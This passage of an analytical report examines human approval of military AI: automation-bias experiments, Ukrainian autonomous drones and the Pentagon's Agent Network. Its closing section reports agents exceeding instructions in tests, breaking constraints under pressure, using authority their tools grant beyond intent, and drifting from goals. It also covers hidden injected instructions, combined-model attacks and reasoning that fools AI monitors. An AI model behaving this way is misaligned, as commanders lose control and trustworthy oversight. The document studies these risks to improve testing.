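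Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, studied the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile the US Navy was designing that operators could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 in a single strike. In the experiment, 64 engineering students with about 90 minutes of training used a printed table to choose which missile to divert to a new target. Each student did the task once with a computer's ranking of the missiles and once without. For half of the students, separate intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account made its recommendation wrong.

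The ranking helped students decide faster but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. They did worse when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. They also spent no more time on the wrong recommendations, which suggests that the conflicting intelligence did not make them stop and think. However, weighing an extra piece of intelligence could have made the task harder even without a ranking, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

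Cummings and Guerlain discussed approval and veto, levels five and six on a ten-level scale of automation, but did not test whether approval works better. They expected a risk of automation bias at both levels, because the operator joins at the end and skips the reasoning that led to the choice. In their next prototype, the computer identified which missiles had enough fuel and the right warhead, and the human chose among them without a ranking.

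They also cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Accurate advice improved the pilots' decisions, but pilots given wrong advice did worse than those given none. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that an aid display the situation instead of instructions unless it is perfectly reliable.

A machine can also mislead people by failing to raise an alert. *Automation* compared the same tasks with and without an automated aid and found that the aid caused people to miss events it did not flag, though it modestly improved performance on other events. The West Point experiment could not measure this effect because participants could revise their answers only after receiving advice. Such misses matter in targeting because some staff in the Iran campaign reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence and could have taken the lack of a warning as a sign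 that the intelligence was current.

### Advice from language models

There seems to be no published controlled experiment in which officers accept or reject a language model's advice on a military decision. The gap is significant because the advisers in the aircraft experiments gave only a short recommendation, whereas a language model can give pages of reasons and answer objections. The closest evidence comes from civilians, from wargames and from a trial at a staff college.

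In one experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), 60 people answered science questions with help from a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. For half of them, the assistant adapted to how much the user trusted it. It gave reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against that answer when trust was high. Among users with low trust, under-reliance (failing to use correct advice) was 44.4 per cent with the adaptive assistant and 65.1 per cent with the non-adaptive one. Among users with high trust, over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) was 42.4 per cent with the adaptive assistant and 56.4 per cent with the non-adaptive one.

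The participants therefore made both kinds of error, depending on how much they trusted the assistant. Averaging their results could have made their trust look well calibrated. The counterarguments helped, but over-reliance remained above 40 per cent. A military version would also need a reliable measure of each officer's trust, and officers might not want to admit distrusting a system their commander had just bought.

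*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the models simulated such teams' responses in separate runs. The experts and models agreed considerably at a high level but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies. The models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them significantly.

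None of the experts received advice from a model, so the wargame does not show whether they would have caught a bad recommendation. It does suggest that catching one might be difficult, because if a plan broadly resembles what experts would do, an approver may overlook the one step experts would have avoided. The models tested are now several generations old, and current ones may behave differently.

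A Small Wars Journal article describes an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College that used language models for mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its orders require. The article concludes that AI sped up text-heavy work and helped where the staff lacked expertise, but that humans had to check the realism of the output, handle the graphics and make the final judgement. This shows which parts of the work need checking, but a commander deciding how much checking to require would also need to know how many errors the staff missed.

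### Explanations, time pressure and deciding first

The studies broadly agree that explanations change how readily people accept advice. In the Israeli experiments, explanations made participants more willing to rely on the system. In *Adjust for Trust*, the effect depended on whether the assistant argued for or against its own answer. But accepting advice more readily helps only when the advice is right. Citing a 2025 review, Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the same review, the most effective designs encourage users to question the output and verify it independently.

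The evidence on time pressure is weaker than one might expect. Horowitz and Kahn consider its effect well established by earlier research, but their own experiment cannot isolate it. Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was hidden.

In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, Humr and Canan (2024) showed 21 images to 192 people, including 43 students at a graduate school for military officers. A simulated AI had labelled the images and was right only 48 per cent of the time. Half the participants had to agree or disagree with each label, while the others only acknowledged it. Separately, the experiment varied how long all participants had, from 5 to 35 seconds, to rate how likely they were to delegate the decision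 to the AI in future.

At most of the time settings, people who had to agree or disagree were more willing to delegate than those who did not. The gaps were largest at 5 and 25 seconds, so time pressure had no steady effect. If the question had only recorded an opinion people already held, about the same share of each group should have been willing to delegate. Asking for a judgement therefore seems to have changed people's attitude to the system. An approval button might have the same effect and increase an officer's trust in a system that doesn't deserve it. However, the study measured only willingness to delegate and did not test how well people found errors.

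It is plausible that an approver judges better by forming an opinion before seeing the machine's answer, since someone without an opinion cannot notice a disagreement. The two aircraft experiments and the robot experiment all used this order, but none had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much it helps. It was not enough in the robot experiment, where participants gave up about half of their right answers even after committing to them. Officers who review a list of targets usually see the machine's proposal first, and may follow wrong advice more often than these participants did.

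### How well the participants represent commanders

Horowitz and Kahn argued in 2023 that the general public was a suitable sample, because low-ranking personnel would identify aircraft and there was no reason to expect them to differ from civilians. But in the later comparison, cadets were much better at the task and much less likely to follow wrong advice, so civilians' error rates are a poor guide to soldiers' error rates.

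The cadets were not commanders either. They were under 23 on average and took part for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course points. The officers in Lushenko's survey were mostly between 36 and 55 and had far more experience, but they only rated descriptions. The Israeli study best combines military participants with a realistic system.

Simulated stakes could distort the results in either direction. Real deaths might make people more careful. Even in the robot experiment, which reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, people were less likely to reverse a decision when they had first identified the target as an ally. But in war, exhaustion, pressure from superiors for results and far more than 12 decisions in a row could make people less careful.

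The experiments also differ from military use in how often the advice was wrong. About half of it was wrong in the aircraft and robot experiments, and no army would keep a targeting system that unreliable for long. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. If a system has an independent 1 in 100 chance of error on each target, an officer who reviews 30 targets has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no errors. The laboratory results therefore probably overestimate how well that officer would spot the first error.

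## Drones in Ukraine: approval before the radio link is lost

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that a drone pilot may lose contact with the drone during its final approach. For the attack to continue after that, the pilot has to approve it while the link still works and let software finish it. Russia and Ukraine both routinely use software that tracks a target a person has chosen. Both have also tried drones that find targets by themselves, which leaves a much larger decision to the machine.

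### Why jamming moves the decision forward

Most of these drones are small first-person-view (FPV) aircraft, which pilots steer by watching video from an onboard camera. According to The Christian Science Monitor, armies once kept jammers for their most valuable equipment, but by 2024 ordinary vehicles and trenches had them too. A jammer beside the target has more effect as the drone approaches, so pilots tend to lose the video just as it becomes most informative.

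Armies can try to protect the link. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, and networks in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. A cable lets the pilot call off an attack until the last moment, but it adds weight and reduces payload and endurance, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank.

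The alternative is for the drone to fly the last stretch without a radio link. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew towards a car and selected it, and a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on. The pilot then let go of the control stick, and the drone followed the car by itself. In combat, the software takes over for the last 500 metres.

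Approval can be very quick. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes combat footage in which a drone lost its signal several times on the way. At 56 seconds, the screen showed that the drone was awaiting confirmation of a target, and by 62 seconds it had locked on.

Newer drone software can lock on to a target from an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in ideal conditions, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Locking on earlier gives better protection against jamming, but from two kilometres a vehicle fills a sixteenth of the screen area that it does from 500 metres. The pilot therefore approves the attack with a worse view and, at 100 kilometres an hour, 72 seconds before impact instead of 18. While the radio link lasts, Ukrainian operators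 can override the software and call off the attack.

### Holding a target and searching for one

Software can track a target with very little information about it. Russia's Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that initially cost about $300, uses contrast with the background to follow whatever moving object the operator has locked on to. According to CSIS, the software does not classify the object as a tank or a truck. The operator alone judges what to attack, and the software cannot detect a mistake such as locking on to an ambulance instead of a military truck.

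A drone that searches for targets needs a target profile. Developers train it on images of certain categories of target, operators send it to an area, and it attacks something there that matches the profile. In the terms of the US directive, the operator has approved a type of target rather than a "specific target group".

Some systems are hard to classify. Ukraine's defence ministry describes drones that an operator flies to a chosen square on the map, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). If the operator has already picked out an object in that square, the software is staying locked on to it, but otherwise it is searching for a target.

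### Spiderweb: people chose the bombers

On 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian bombers deep inside Russia. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), the operation took 18 months to plan. The SBU smuggled drones and explosives into Russia. Trucks carried 117 drones in wooden containers with remotely opened roofs towards five airbases. One of the five attacks failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

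The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) says its best operators gathered at a control point for the attack. They controlled the drones through mobile phone networks with a noticeable delay, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and according to Janes, they probably took manual control once the drones were near the aircraft. The SBU says that when some drones lost their signal, they "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route" and detonated at a designated target.

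Accounts differ on how advanced this software was. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says that ArduPilot, an old open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists, kept the drones on their paths, which requires no AI. Dev.ua reports that SBU teams had studied what the bombers looked like, and Just Security describes onboard vision that could identify and prioritize targets. It is unclear how many drones finished the attack without a pilot.

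The SBU claimed to have destroyed 41 aircraft. Janes used videos and satellite images to count 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged, or at most 22, about half the SBU's figure.

Spiderweb was an unusually easy case for approval in advance. The targets were large, distinctive aircraft parked on military airfields, and the planners had over a year to study them. A drone that lost contact and hit the wrong aircraft would still probably have hit a military one.

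### The V2U and the strike on Zaporizhzhia

Eight days after Spiderweb, Ukrainian military intelligence published details of a Russian drone called the V2U. The agency said the drone's key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Ukraine has an interest in publicizing such weapons, and Long War Journal repeated the claim in *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) with the caveat "if these reports are true". That month, the Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

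Later evidence favours the Ukrainian account. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile modems, but those from October and November had no means of communication, so nobody was steering them. Operators could still have loaded a particular target before launch, so the lack of communication alone does not show that the drones chose their targets. CSIS also points to an onboard computer capable of running AI and to image-recognition software trained to spot vehicles, infrastructure and people.

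In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS treats this as a group decision by the drones. But V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven.

The evidence is stronger for a strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation of the strike. About six Molniya drones flew in without transmitting radio signals, and they had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Ukrainian specialists could read the software on an unencrypted minicomputer and see what kinds of target it had been trained to attack. This evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, though the newspaper's reporters also saw two wrecked drones and photographed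 the computers inside.

Hindustan Times reports that Russian operators sent the drones towards a city petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, and that the software most likely chose the station's propane tanks as the target. One drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It had no pilot who could have seen the people and turned away, though a piloted drone might have missed too.

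These drones were the same model that normally just keeps tracking a target that an operator has chosen. They differed in their software, which outsiders could identify only because they recovered the wreckage. An agreement that permits one use and bans the other would therefore be hard to enforce.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a 2024 trial in which drones flew to the front with no video or control link. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters took part near Bakhmut and killed two Russian soldiers. The company is the only source for this account, and it says it has not repeated the trial. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said Ukrainian forces are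 also testing AI that selects targets in Crimea.

### How much the hit rates prove

In 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent. The official blamed jamming and predicted a hit rate of about 80 per cent with AI. CSIS later reported that, with autonomous navigation, hit rates rose from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent and the number of drones needed per target fell from eight or nine to one or two. The two changes are consistent, since a unit needs an average of nearly seven drones per hit at a hit rate of 15 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

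But the CSIS study relies on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who want to sell the technology or attract support for it. It also counts a strike as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius". The Fourth Law, which sells a target-lock module from $150, claims the module multiplies hit rates by two to five. An increase is plausible, since a drone that ignores jamming should hit more often, but its size is uncertain. None of these figures measures how often the drone locked on to the wrong object.

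The best-documented test has the same limitation. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, describes a September 2026 trial with seven manufacturers. Each drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six manufacturers passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. A system that hits half the time would have a 50 per cent chance of passing. The published criteria do not cover sparing a vehicle.

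Ukraine's use of AI-guided drones is growing. It began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The ministry said that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold between January and September 2026, but gave no starting number. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an unnamed defence source who said Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet has a range of over 200 kilometres.

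The ministry says that a human still decides on each strike, but Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when jamming prevents human control. Both could be true if the ministry counts sending a drone to an area as the decision to strike.

### Limits in place of intent

A drone without a radio link is the closest machine equivalent to the American paratroopers scattered over Sicily. But the drones in Ukraine could only carry out choices that people had made beforehand, while the paratroopers could act on the purpose of the operation.

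| Case | What people chose | What was left to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian target lock | One vehicle | The final flight path |
| Spiderweb, after signal loss | Airfield, route and bombers | The final approach, perhaps the choice among bombers |
| Zaporizhzhia | A petrol station and trained categories | The object to hit |
| Ukrainian trial of 2024 | An area | Every target found there |

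Target-lock software is less like a subordinate than a guided missile, because it has no room for initiative. The drones in the last two rows have the most freedom, but they don't understand the purpose any better, so limits on area, time and target type have to replace the commander's intent.

Of these limits, area may matter most. Suppose a drone's software recognizes 95 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a stretch of front with 20 military vehicles and five civilian ones, it would on average flag 19 real targets and 0.1 false ones. In a town with 20 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, it would on average flag 19 real targets and 20 false ones, so more than half of the vehicles it flagged would be civilian. Patriot's classifier was unreliable in a sky full of friendly aircraft for much the same reason.

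A time limit on approval matters because the scene can change afterwards. During an 18-second final approach, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres, so it could still drive into the blast. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia would have needed more than eight minutes to fly from the front line, enough time for people to gather at a site that was empty at launch. A drone's battery limits how long it can search, but a commander can set a shorter limit by having the approval expire.

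A drone that finds no clear match can break off its attack, and less is lost than when soldiers do so. Some attack drones cost as little as $400, so a commander can afford to lose many of them to avoid one bad strike. Breaking off does more military harm if the target that escapes is about to kill Ukrainian soldiers.

### Dead operators and surrendering soldiers

The case for autonomy rests largely on the danger to drone operators. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, which argues for accepting more autonomy in some roles, reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in its worst week to attacks by Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Evacuating the wounded can take one to three days. Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Its frontline units operate at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorized strength, some at 30 per cent, and Fedorov disclosed that 200,000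 troops were absent without leave.

These losses are a strong argument for moving operators away from the front, but a weaker one for letting software choose targets. Ukraine's near-term goal is to let operators control drones from anywhere in the country, and in Spiderweb operators worked at a great distance. Target lock also helps with the shortage, since soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS. But pilots trained so briefly may be worse at noticing that the software has marked the wrong vehicle.

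Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, made the broader argument to NPR that Ukraine will lose if Russia lets AI make decisions in microseconds while Ukraine waits for humans. He sells autonomous drones, but his argument is convincing for air defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a human approving each shot. Its targets carry no people, and people on the ground could die if it had to wait for approval during a mass attack. The main danger, as with Patriot, is that it could hit a friendly aircraft in the same airspace.

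Vadym, whose company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people, told the BBC that AI may fail to tell Ukrainian soldiers from Russian ones because they may wear the same uniform. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* also raises the problem of recognizing civilians and soldiers who want to surrender. Tighter limits can reduce the risk to civilians by keeping drones out of towns, but they do little to protect a surrendering soldier, who is in the same place at the same time, and in the same uniform, as one still fighting.

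Surrendering to a drone is a practical problem in this war. A captured Russian soldier quoted by CSIS had seen only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until the moment of surrender. A pilot watching the video may notice raised hands and turn the drone away. Limiting drones that search for targets to attacking vehicles and equipment would help, though a tank crew can surrender too. DevDroid's guns could fire automatically, but the company has left that function off until it knows when it is safe to use.

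## Agent Network and the problem of testing AI agents for headquarters

The drones in Ukraine carry out choices that people made before launch. AI agents in a headquarters work earlier, gathering the information and drafting the options that people choose from. Staff officers usually have more time than a drone pilot, and they don't need a radio link to refuse a proposal. But an agent can influence their decision well before anyone approves it, and the usual tests of military software may not reveal when that influence is harmful.

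### What the Pentagon launched

On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme that brings AI agents into battle management, decision support and targeting. It is one of seven priority projects in a January AI strategy, where the Department of War (2026) described its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the US military commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America.

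According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into clearly presented options for commanders "within seconds". MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting. Units would use agents from a common network instead of building their own.

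The project builds on technology from Palantir, which makes Maven, and from Lumbra, a newer company whose software coordinates AI tools. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so the agents will influence a lot of staff work if they reach those users.

The Pentagon promises that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It also promises rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight throughout development and fielding. The announcement contains no error rates, no minimum review time and no description of what a commander will see besides the options.

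The promise about decisions is probably accurate, since nothing public suggests that these agents can fire a weapon, but it covers only the final choice. An agent could nominate every target a commander considers without "selecting" any of them in the Pentagon's sense. It is also unclear how closely people will check the agents' other work. MeriTalk describes humans in "supervisory roles", which could mean approving each step or just watching with the power to veto.

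### The case for agents on a staff

A military staff divides its work among sections such as intelligence, operations and logistics. In the CSIS study *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) argue that this structure has changed little in 200 years and is too slow for a war with China. Chinese doctrine aims to disrupt American decision-making with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range missiles, and a large headquarters is easy to disrupt. Jensen and Strohmeyer also think that big staffs have undermined mission command by trying to control both planning and execution. They argue that a much smaller staff with AI agents could produce options in minutes instead of days.

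They compare three designs, each drawn from the work of a different sociologist.

| Design | What the agents do | What the people do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked Staff | Each agent handles one function, such as intelligence or logistics, and passes its results to the others | Specialists review the output of their own agent | Agents may pursue conflicting priorities, and an enemy can cut the links between them |
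| Relational Staff | Competing clusters of agents each draft a whole plan | One or a few "switchers", probably including the commander, choose among the plans | Everything depends on a few highly trained people, whom an enemy could target |
| Adaptive Staff | A planning agent drafts options, and operations agents keep revising them | A small staff steers the agents through repeated feedback | Constant revision can overload the staff and make recommendations hard to trace |

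The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude access to more than 200 texts on sociology, staff history and military doctrine. They asked the models to design the staffs, list their strengths and weaknesses, and assess how each would cope with a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and an amphibious landing. Experienced officers then discussed the results in three workshops of about ten officers each. The Adaptive Staff received the highest average score, 4.39, against 3.90 for the Relational Staff and 3.59 for the Networked Staff.

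The difference was statistically significant, but this shows only that the language models scored one design higher fairly consistently. No staff of any of the three kinds did any planning. The same models that helped develop the designs also scored them, and the averages compare the new designs with one another, not with today's staff. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative", although they write "Adaptive wins" in their summary. According to the official summary, Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, the Pentagon's AI office, which now leads Agent Network, funded the research. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose software the researchers used.

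The scoring also treated human involvement partly as a drawback. ChatGPT marked down the Relational Staff in the missile scenario because people could become bottlenecks. Jensen and Strohmeyer also see value in human involvement. They cite the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders during the Cuban Missile Crisis and call human switchers an "irreplaceable safeguard" in the unstable first phase of a blockade. They still prefer the Adaptive Staff overall.

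That preference complicates approval. In the Adaptive Staff, no decision is final, because the agents keep adjusting the plan to new information. A commander who approves a plan at noon may find a different one in force by two o'clock, so somebody has to decide which changes need new approval. In the other two designs, a person reviews a finished product, which is slower but makes it clear what that person agreed to.

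The study makes a plausible case for experimenting with agents. A small staff that could explore 20 plans in the time it now takes to write two might well find a better one. Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend several years of wargames that pit competing staff designs against common scenarios, with annual reports to Congress. These games would provide much better evidence than the models' scores. They might also show what a staff loses when it no longer plans for itself, since officers learn a good deal about an operation by planning it.

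### How options take shape before approval

Imagine that a commander wants to slow the flow of enemy supplies across a river. An agent could influence the decision in four steps:

1. It chooses which sources to query. It picks satellite images and radar, which are good for counting trucks, and skips reports from aid agencies.
2. It interprets the results and concludes that the northern bridge carries most of the supplies.
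3. It develops options. Blocking the road beyond the bridge would take longer to work out, so it drops that idea.
4. It shows the commander three ways to bomb the northern bridge, each with a different weapon.

The commander studies the options carefully and picks the weapon that will do the least damage. This is real human judgement, but only about the weapon. Nobody has considered whether refugees cross the bridge at night, which they could have learned from the aid agencies' reports. The commander could still truthfully say afterwards that a human made the final decision.

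*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent gains decision rights when it selects its own sources, because the selection determines what the commander can reason about. The paper illustrates this with eight fictional vignettes. In one, an agent maintains a picture of the sea and air around a group of warships. It judges where the picture has gaps and chooses which ships and aircraft to ask for data. If it misses a gap, it won't request the data to fill it, and the picture will look complete.

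Filtering can save time that a soldier under fire may not have. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, a US Army War College publication, describes a scene in which Ukrainian software reduces a mass of battlefield data to the one alert that matters to a soldier named Shevchenko. A suspected armoured column has stopped three kilometres to the north, and the AI flags the location as a possible artillery staging point. Shevchenko requests a strike without needing the full video feeds or layers of reports, but he also loses the material that could have revealed a mistake.

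Human staffs also shape the commander's options. Jensen and Strohmeyer borrow from the sociologist Bruno Latour the idea that maps, estimates and orders reflect the biases of the people who made them, and no commander has ever seen all the raw information. However, a commander can ask a staff officer what the plan leaves out, and officers from other sections often object while it is still a draft. Richard and colleagues describe a case in which separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound by itself, but the plans assume different troop positions and timetables. Human staff sections had a chance to notice such conflicts when they coordinated plans, and that check disappears if software does the coordinating.

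If three commands use agents built on the same model, the agents may all overlook the same kind of option, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The competing clusters in the Relational Staff would therefore be more useful if they ran on different models and consulted different sources.

### Why test results may not carry over

Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence existing tests can justify in such agents. They screened 26 documents, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They examined each practice for assumptions about the system under test, found eight, and concluded that AI agents weaken all of them.

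Richard and colleagues divide justified confidence into three parts: a claim about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument that connects the two. For a military radio, the claim might be that it works at minus 30 degrees, and the evidence might come from a cold chamber. The argument is that soldiers will receive the same radio and use it in similar cold. For agents, Richard and colleagues consider this argument the weakest part. An agent can pass every test and then operate in the field with different tools, different sources and memory contents that did not exist during testing.

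The review included no experiments. Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from how agents and the tests work, so they give reasons for caution but cannot estimate how often an agent would fail. They also relied on public documents, so they may have missed solutions already found in classified programmes. They added about a dozen interviews, but chose the experts through personal contacts. In 2026, agents from leading AI developers exceeded their instructions during tests, which suggests that the concern is more than theoretical.

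Four of the eight assumptions are fairly quick to explain:

- **Testers can list the inputs in advance.** An agent finds many of its inputs while it works, and a document it retrieves may contain hidden instructions from an enemy.
- **The connected systems stay the same.** In one vignette, another country joins a coalition's agent network with its own rules of engagement, and the certified list of connections becomes obsolete.
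- **Repeated trials show stable behaviour.** Two staffs that give a planning agent identical information may receive different plans, because small variations early on affect every later step.
- **Parts behave the same once combined.** Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a malicious user obtained unsafe output from two models less than 3 per cent of the time when attacking them separately, but 43 per cent of the time by combining them.

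Long tasks make variation more serious. If an agent has a 98 per cent chance of making the right choice at each of 30 steps, and the errors are independent, it has only a 55 per cent chance of completing all 30 without an error. Some errors will be harmless and the agent may correct others, but a test of single steps would still make it look much more reliable than it is over the whole task.

The other four assumptions bear more directly on what a human approver can know.

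### Actions that nobody listed

Testers cannot try everything a program might do, so they sort its possible behaviour into groups and test an example from each. This works well for a program that converts map coordinates, because if it handles one point in a region correctly, it will probably handle nearby points too.

In one vignette, an agent that assigns units to tasks proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit to a different support area. The other takes away the unit protecting the main attacking force, one hour before the attack. A tester would probably group both as "unit reassignments" and check only one, and the agent would pass if that one were the maintenance unit's move.

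Listing every possible move would be impractical. With 20 units and ten tasks, each unit can switch to nine other tasks, which makes 180 possible moves. There are nearly six million possible sequences of three moves, even before considering timing, and it was timing that made the second move in the vignette dangerous.

Testers can instead examine the steps an agent takes, including the sources it uses and the order of its actions. Checking only the final plan could miss that an agent ignored a restriction on the way to an acceptable plan, and the same shortcut could be disastrous next time. But somebody has to define which steps are acceptable. Richard and colleagues warn that if nobody does, an agent exercises whatever authority its tools give it, whether or not a commander intended to grant that authority. For example, an agent given write access to the tasking system to correct spelling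 can also reassign a battalion.

### Evidence that ages as memory grows

The Pentagon normally repeats tests when a supplier changes the software. An agent with a lasting memory can change its behaviour without a software change, because what it remembers affects what it does next. A test from March may then be a poor guide to how the agent behaves in June, even if the version number is the same.

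Richard and colleagues return to the warships for an example. Officers work in shifts, and the agent preserves the picture so that each new officer can take over quickly. It also preserves its own inferences without separating them from observations. At 2 a.m., the agent might conclude from a contact's slow speed that the contact is a fishing boat. By the third shift, an officer may take "fishing boat" for something a sailor saw. The incoming officer would need a display that separates inferences from observations.

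At Minab, an old classification stayed in a database for years. An agent's memory could cause a similar error that is harder to notice, because the agent might rewrite a summary every day and give it a new date while the underlying observation is months old. An officer who checks only the summary's date would wrongly think the information was recent.

Correcting a fact is also difficult once an agent has copied it into summaries, plans and messages to other agents, because whoever corrects the original must also find the copies. Richard and colleagues cite some research on automatically tracing and repairing the entries that depend on the original, but damage can accumulate before the repair reaches every copy.

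Commanders could avoid much of this by erasing the agent's memory after each shift. The test evidence would stay relevant for longer, but the new officer would lose the continuity that made the agent useful. As a compromise, commanders might keep the agent's observations and delete its inferences, so that it has to draw them again from current information. This would take more computing time and would work only if the agent had correctly labelled which were which.

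### Initiative or misread intent

In the vignette closest to mission command, an agent coordinates several levels of command and changes their priorities as the campaign develops. It might do so in response to new intelligence, as its users want, or because it has misunderstood the commander's intent. Richard and colleagues point out that both produce the same visible result, an order with new priorities. Lower levels then change their own tasks to match, so a misunderstanding at the top can spread through the whole force before anyone questions it.

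Suppose a commander wants to keep a coast road open "so that supplies and civilians can move", and an agent orders engineers to move from the western bridge to the eastern one. The agent could give this same order for two different reasons. It may have learned that enemy artillery is about to attack the eastern bridge, in which case the transfer is sensible. Or it may have reduced the commander's sentence to "move as many trucks as possible" and chosen the eastern bridge because it carries more trucks, even though the western bridge is the civilians' only way out.

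Commanders also face this problem with human subordinates, and they manage it through shared training, experience of each other and conversation. An officer who moved the engineers could explain why, and the commander would probably know whether that officer tends to forget about civilians. An agent can also explain its action, but the explanation may sound convincing without describing the real cause.

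Automated checking has the same weakness. Some testers use a second AI model to judge an agent's recorded reasoning. In research cited by Richard and colleagues, changing the written reasoning but not the actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Persuasive reasoning could probably mislead a tired staff officer too.

A more promising method is to replay the situation with one thing changed. Testers could remove the report about enemy artillery and run the agent again from the same starting point. If the agent transfers the engineers in 18 of 20 runs with the report and 17 of 20 without it, the report was not the main reason. If it transfers them in only 2 of 20 without the report, the report clearly mattered. The method requires a full record of what the agent received, including answers from other systems. The result applies only to the recorded situation and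 cannot prove that the agent understood the intent, because an agent that gives weight only to trucks might still respond to the artillery report.

No accepted test exists for this kind of drift. Researchers have proposed several measures, but Richard and colleagues consider them early and unstandardized. The studies they cite show that agents can gradually depart from an assigned goal in long tasks or under pressure. In one set of tests, many advanced models broke constraints under pressure, and newer generations were not reliably safer.

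Forbidding agents to change priorities would remove the risk but also much of the reason for using them, and requiring approval for every change would bring back the workload that Moltke warned about. A sensible middle course is for the commander to state more of the intent than a human subordinate would need. In the example, the commander could add that at least one route for civilians must stay open. An agent can still misread that sentence, but a checker can test whether a proposed order violates it.

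### Whether an operator can supervise

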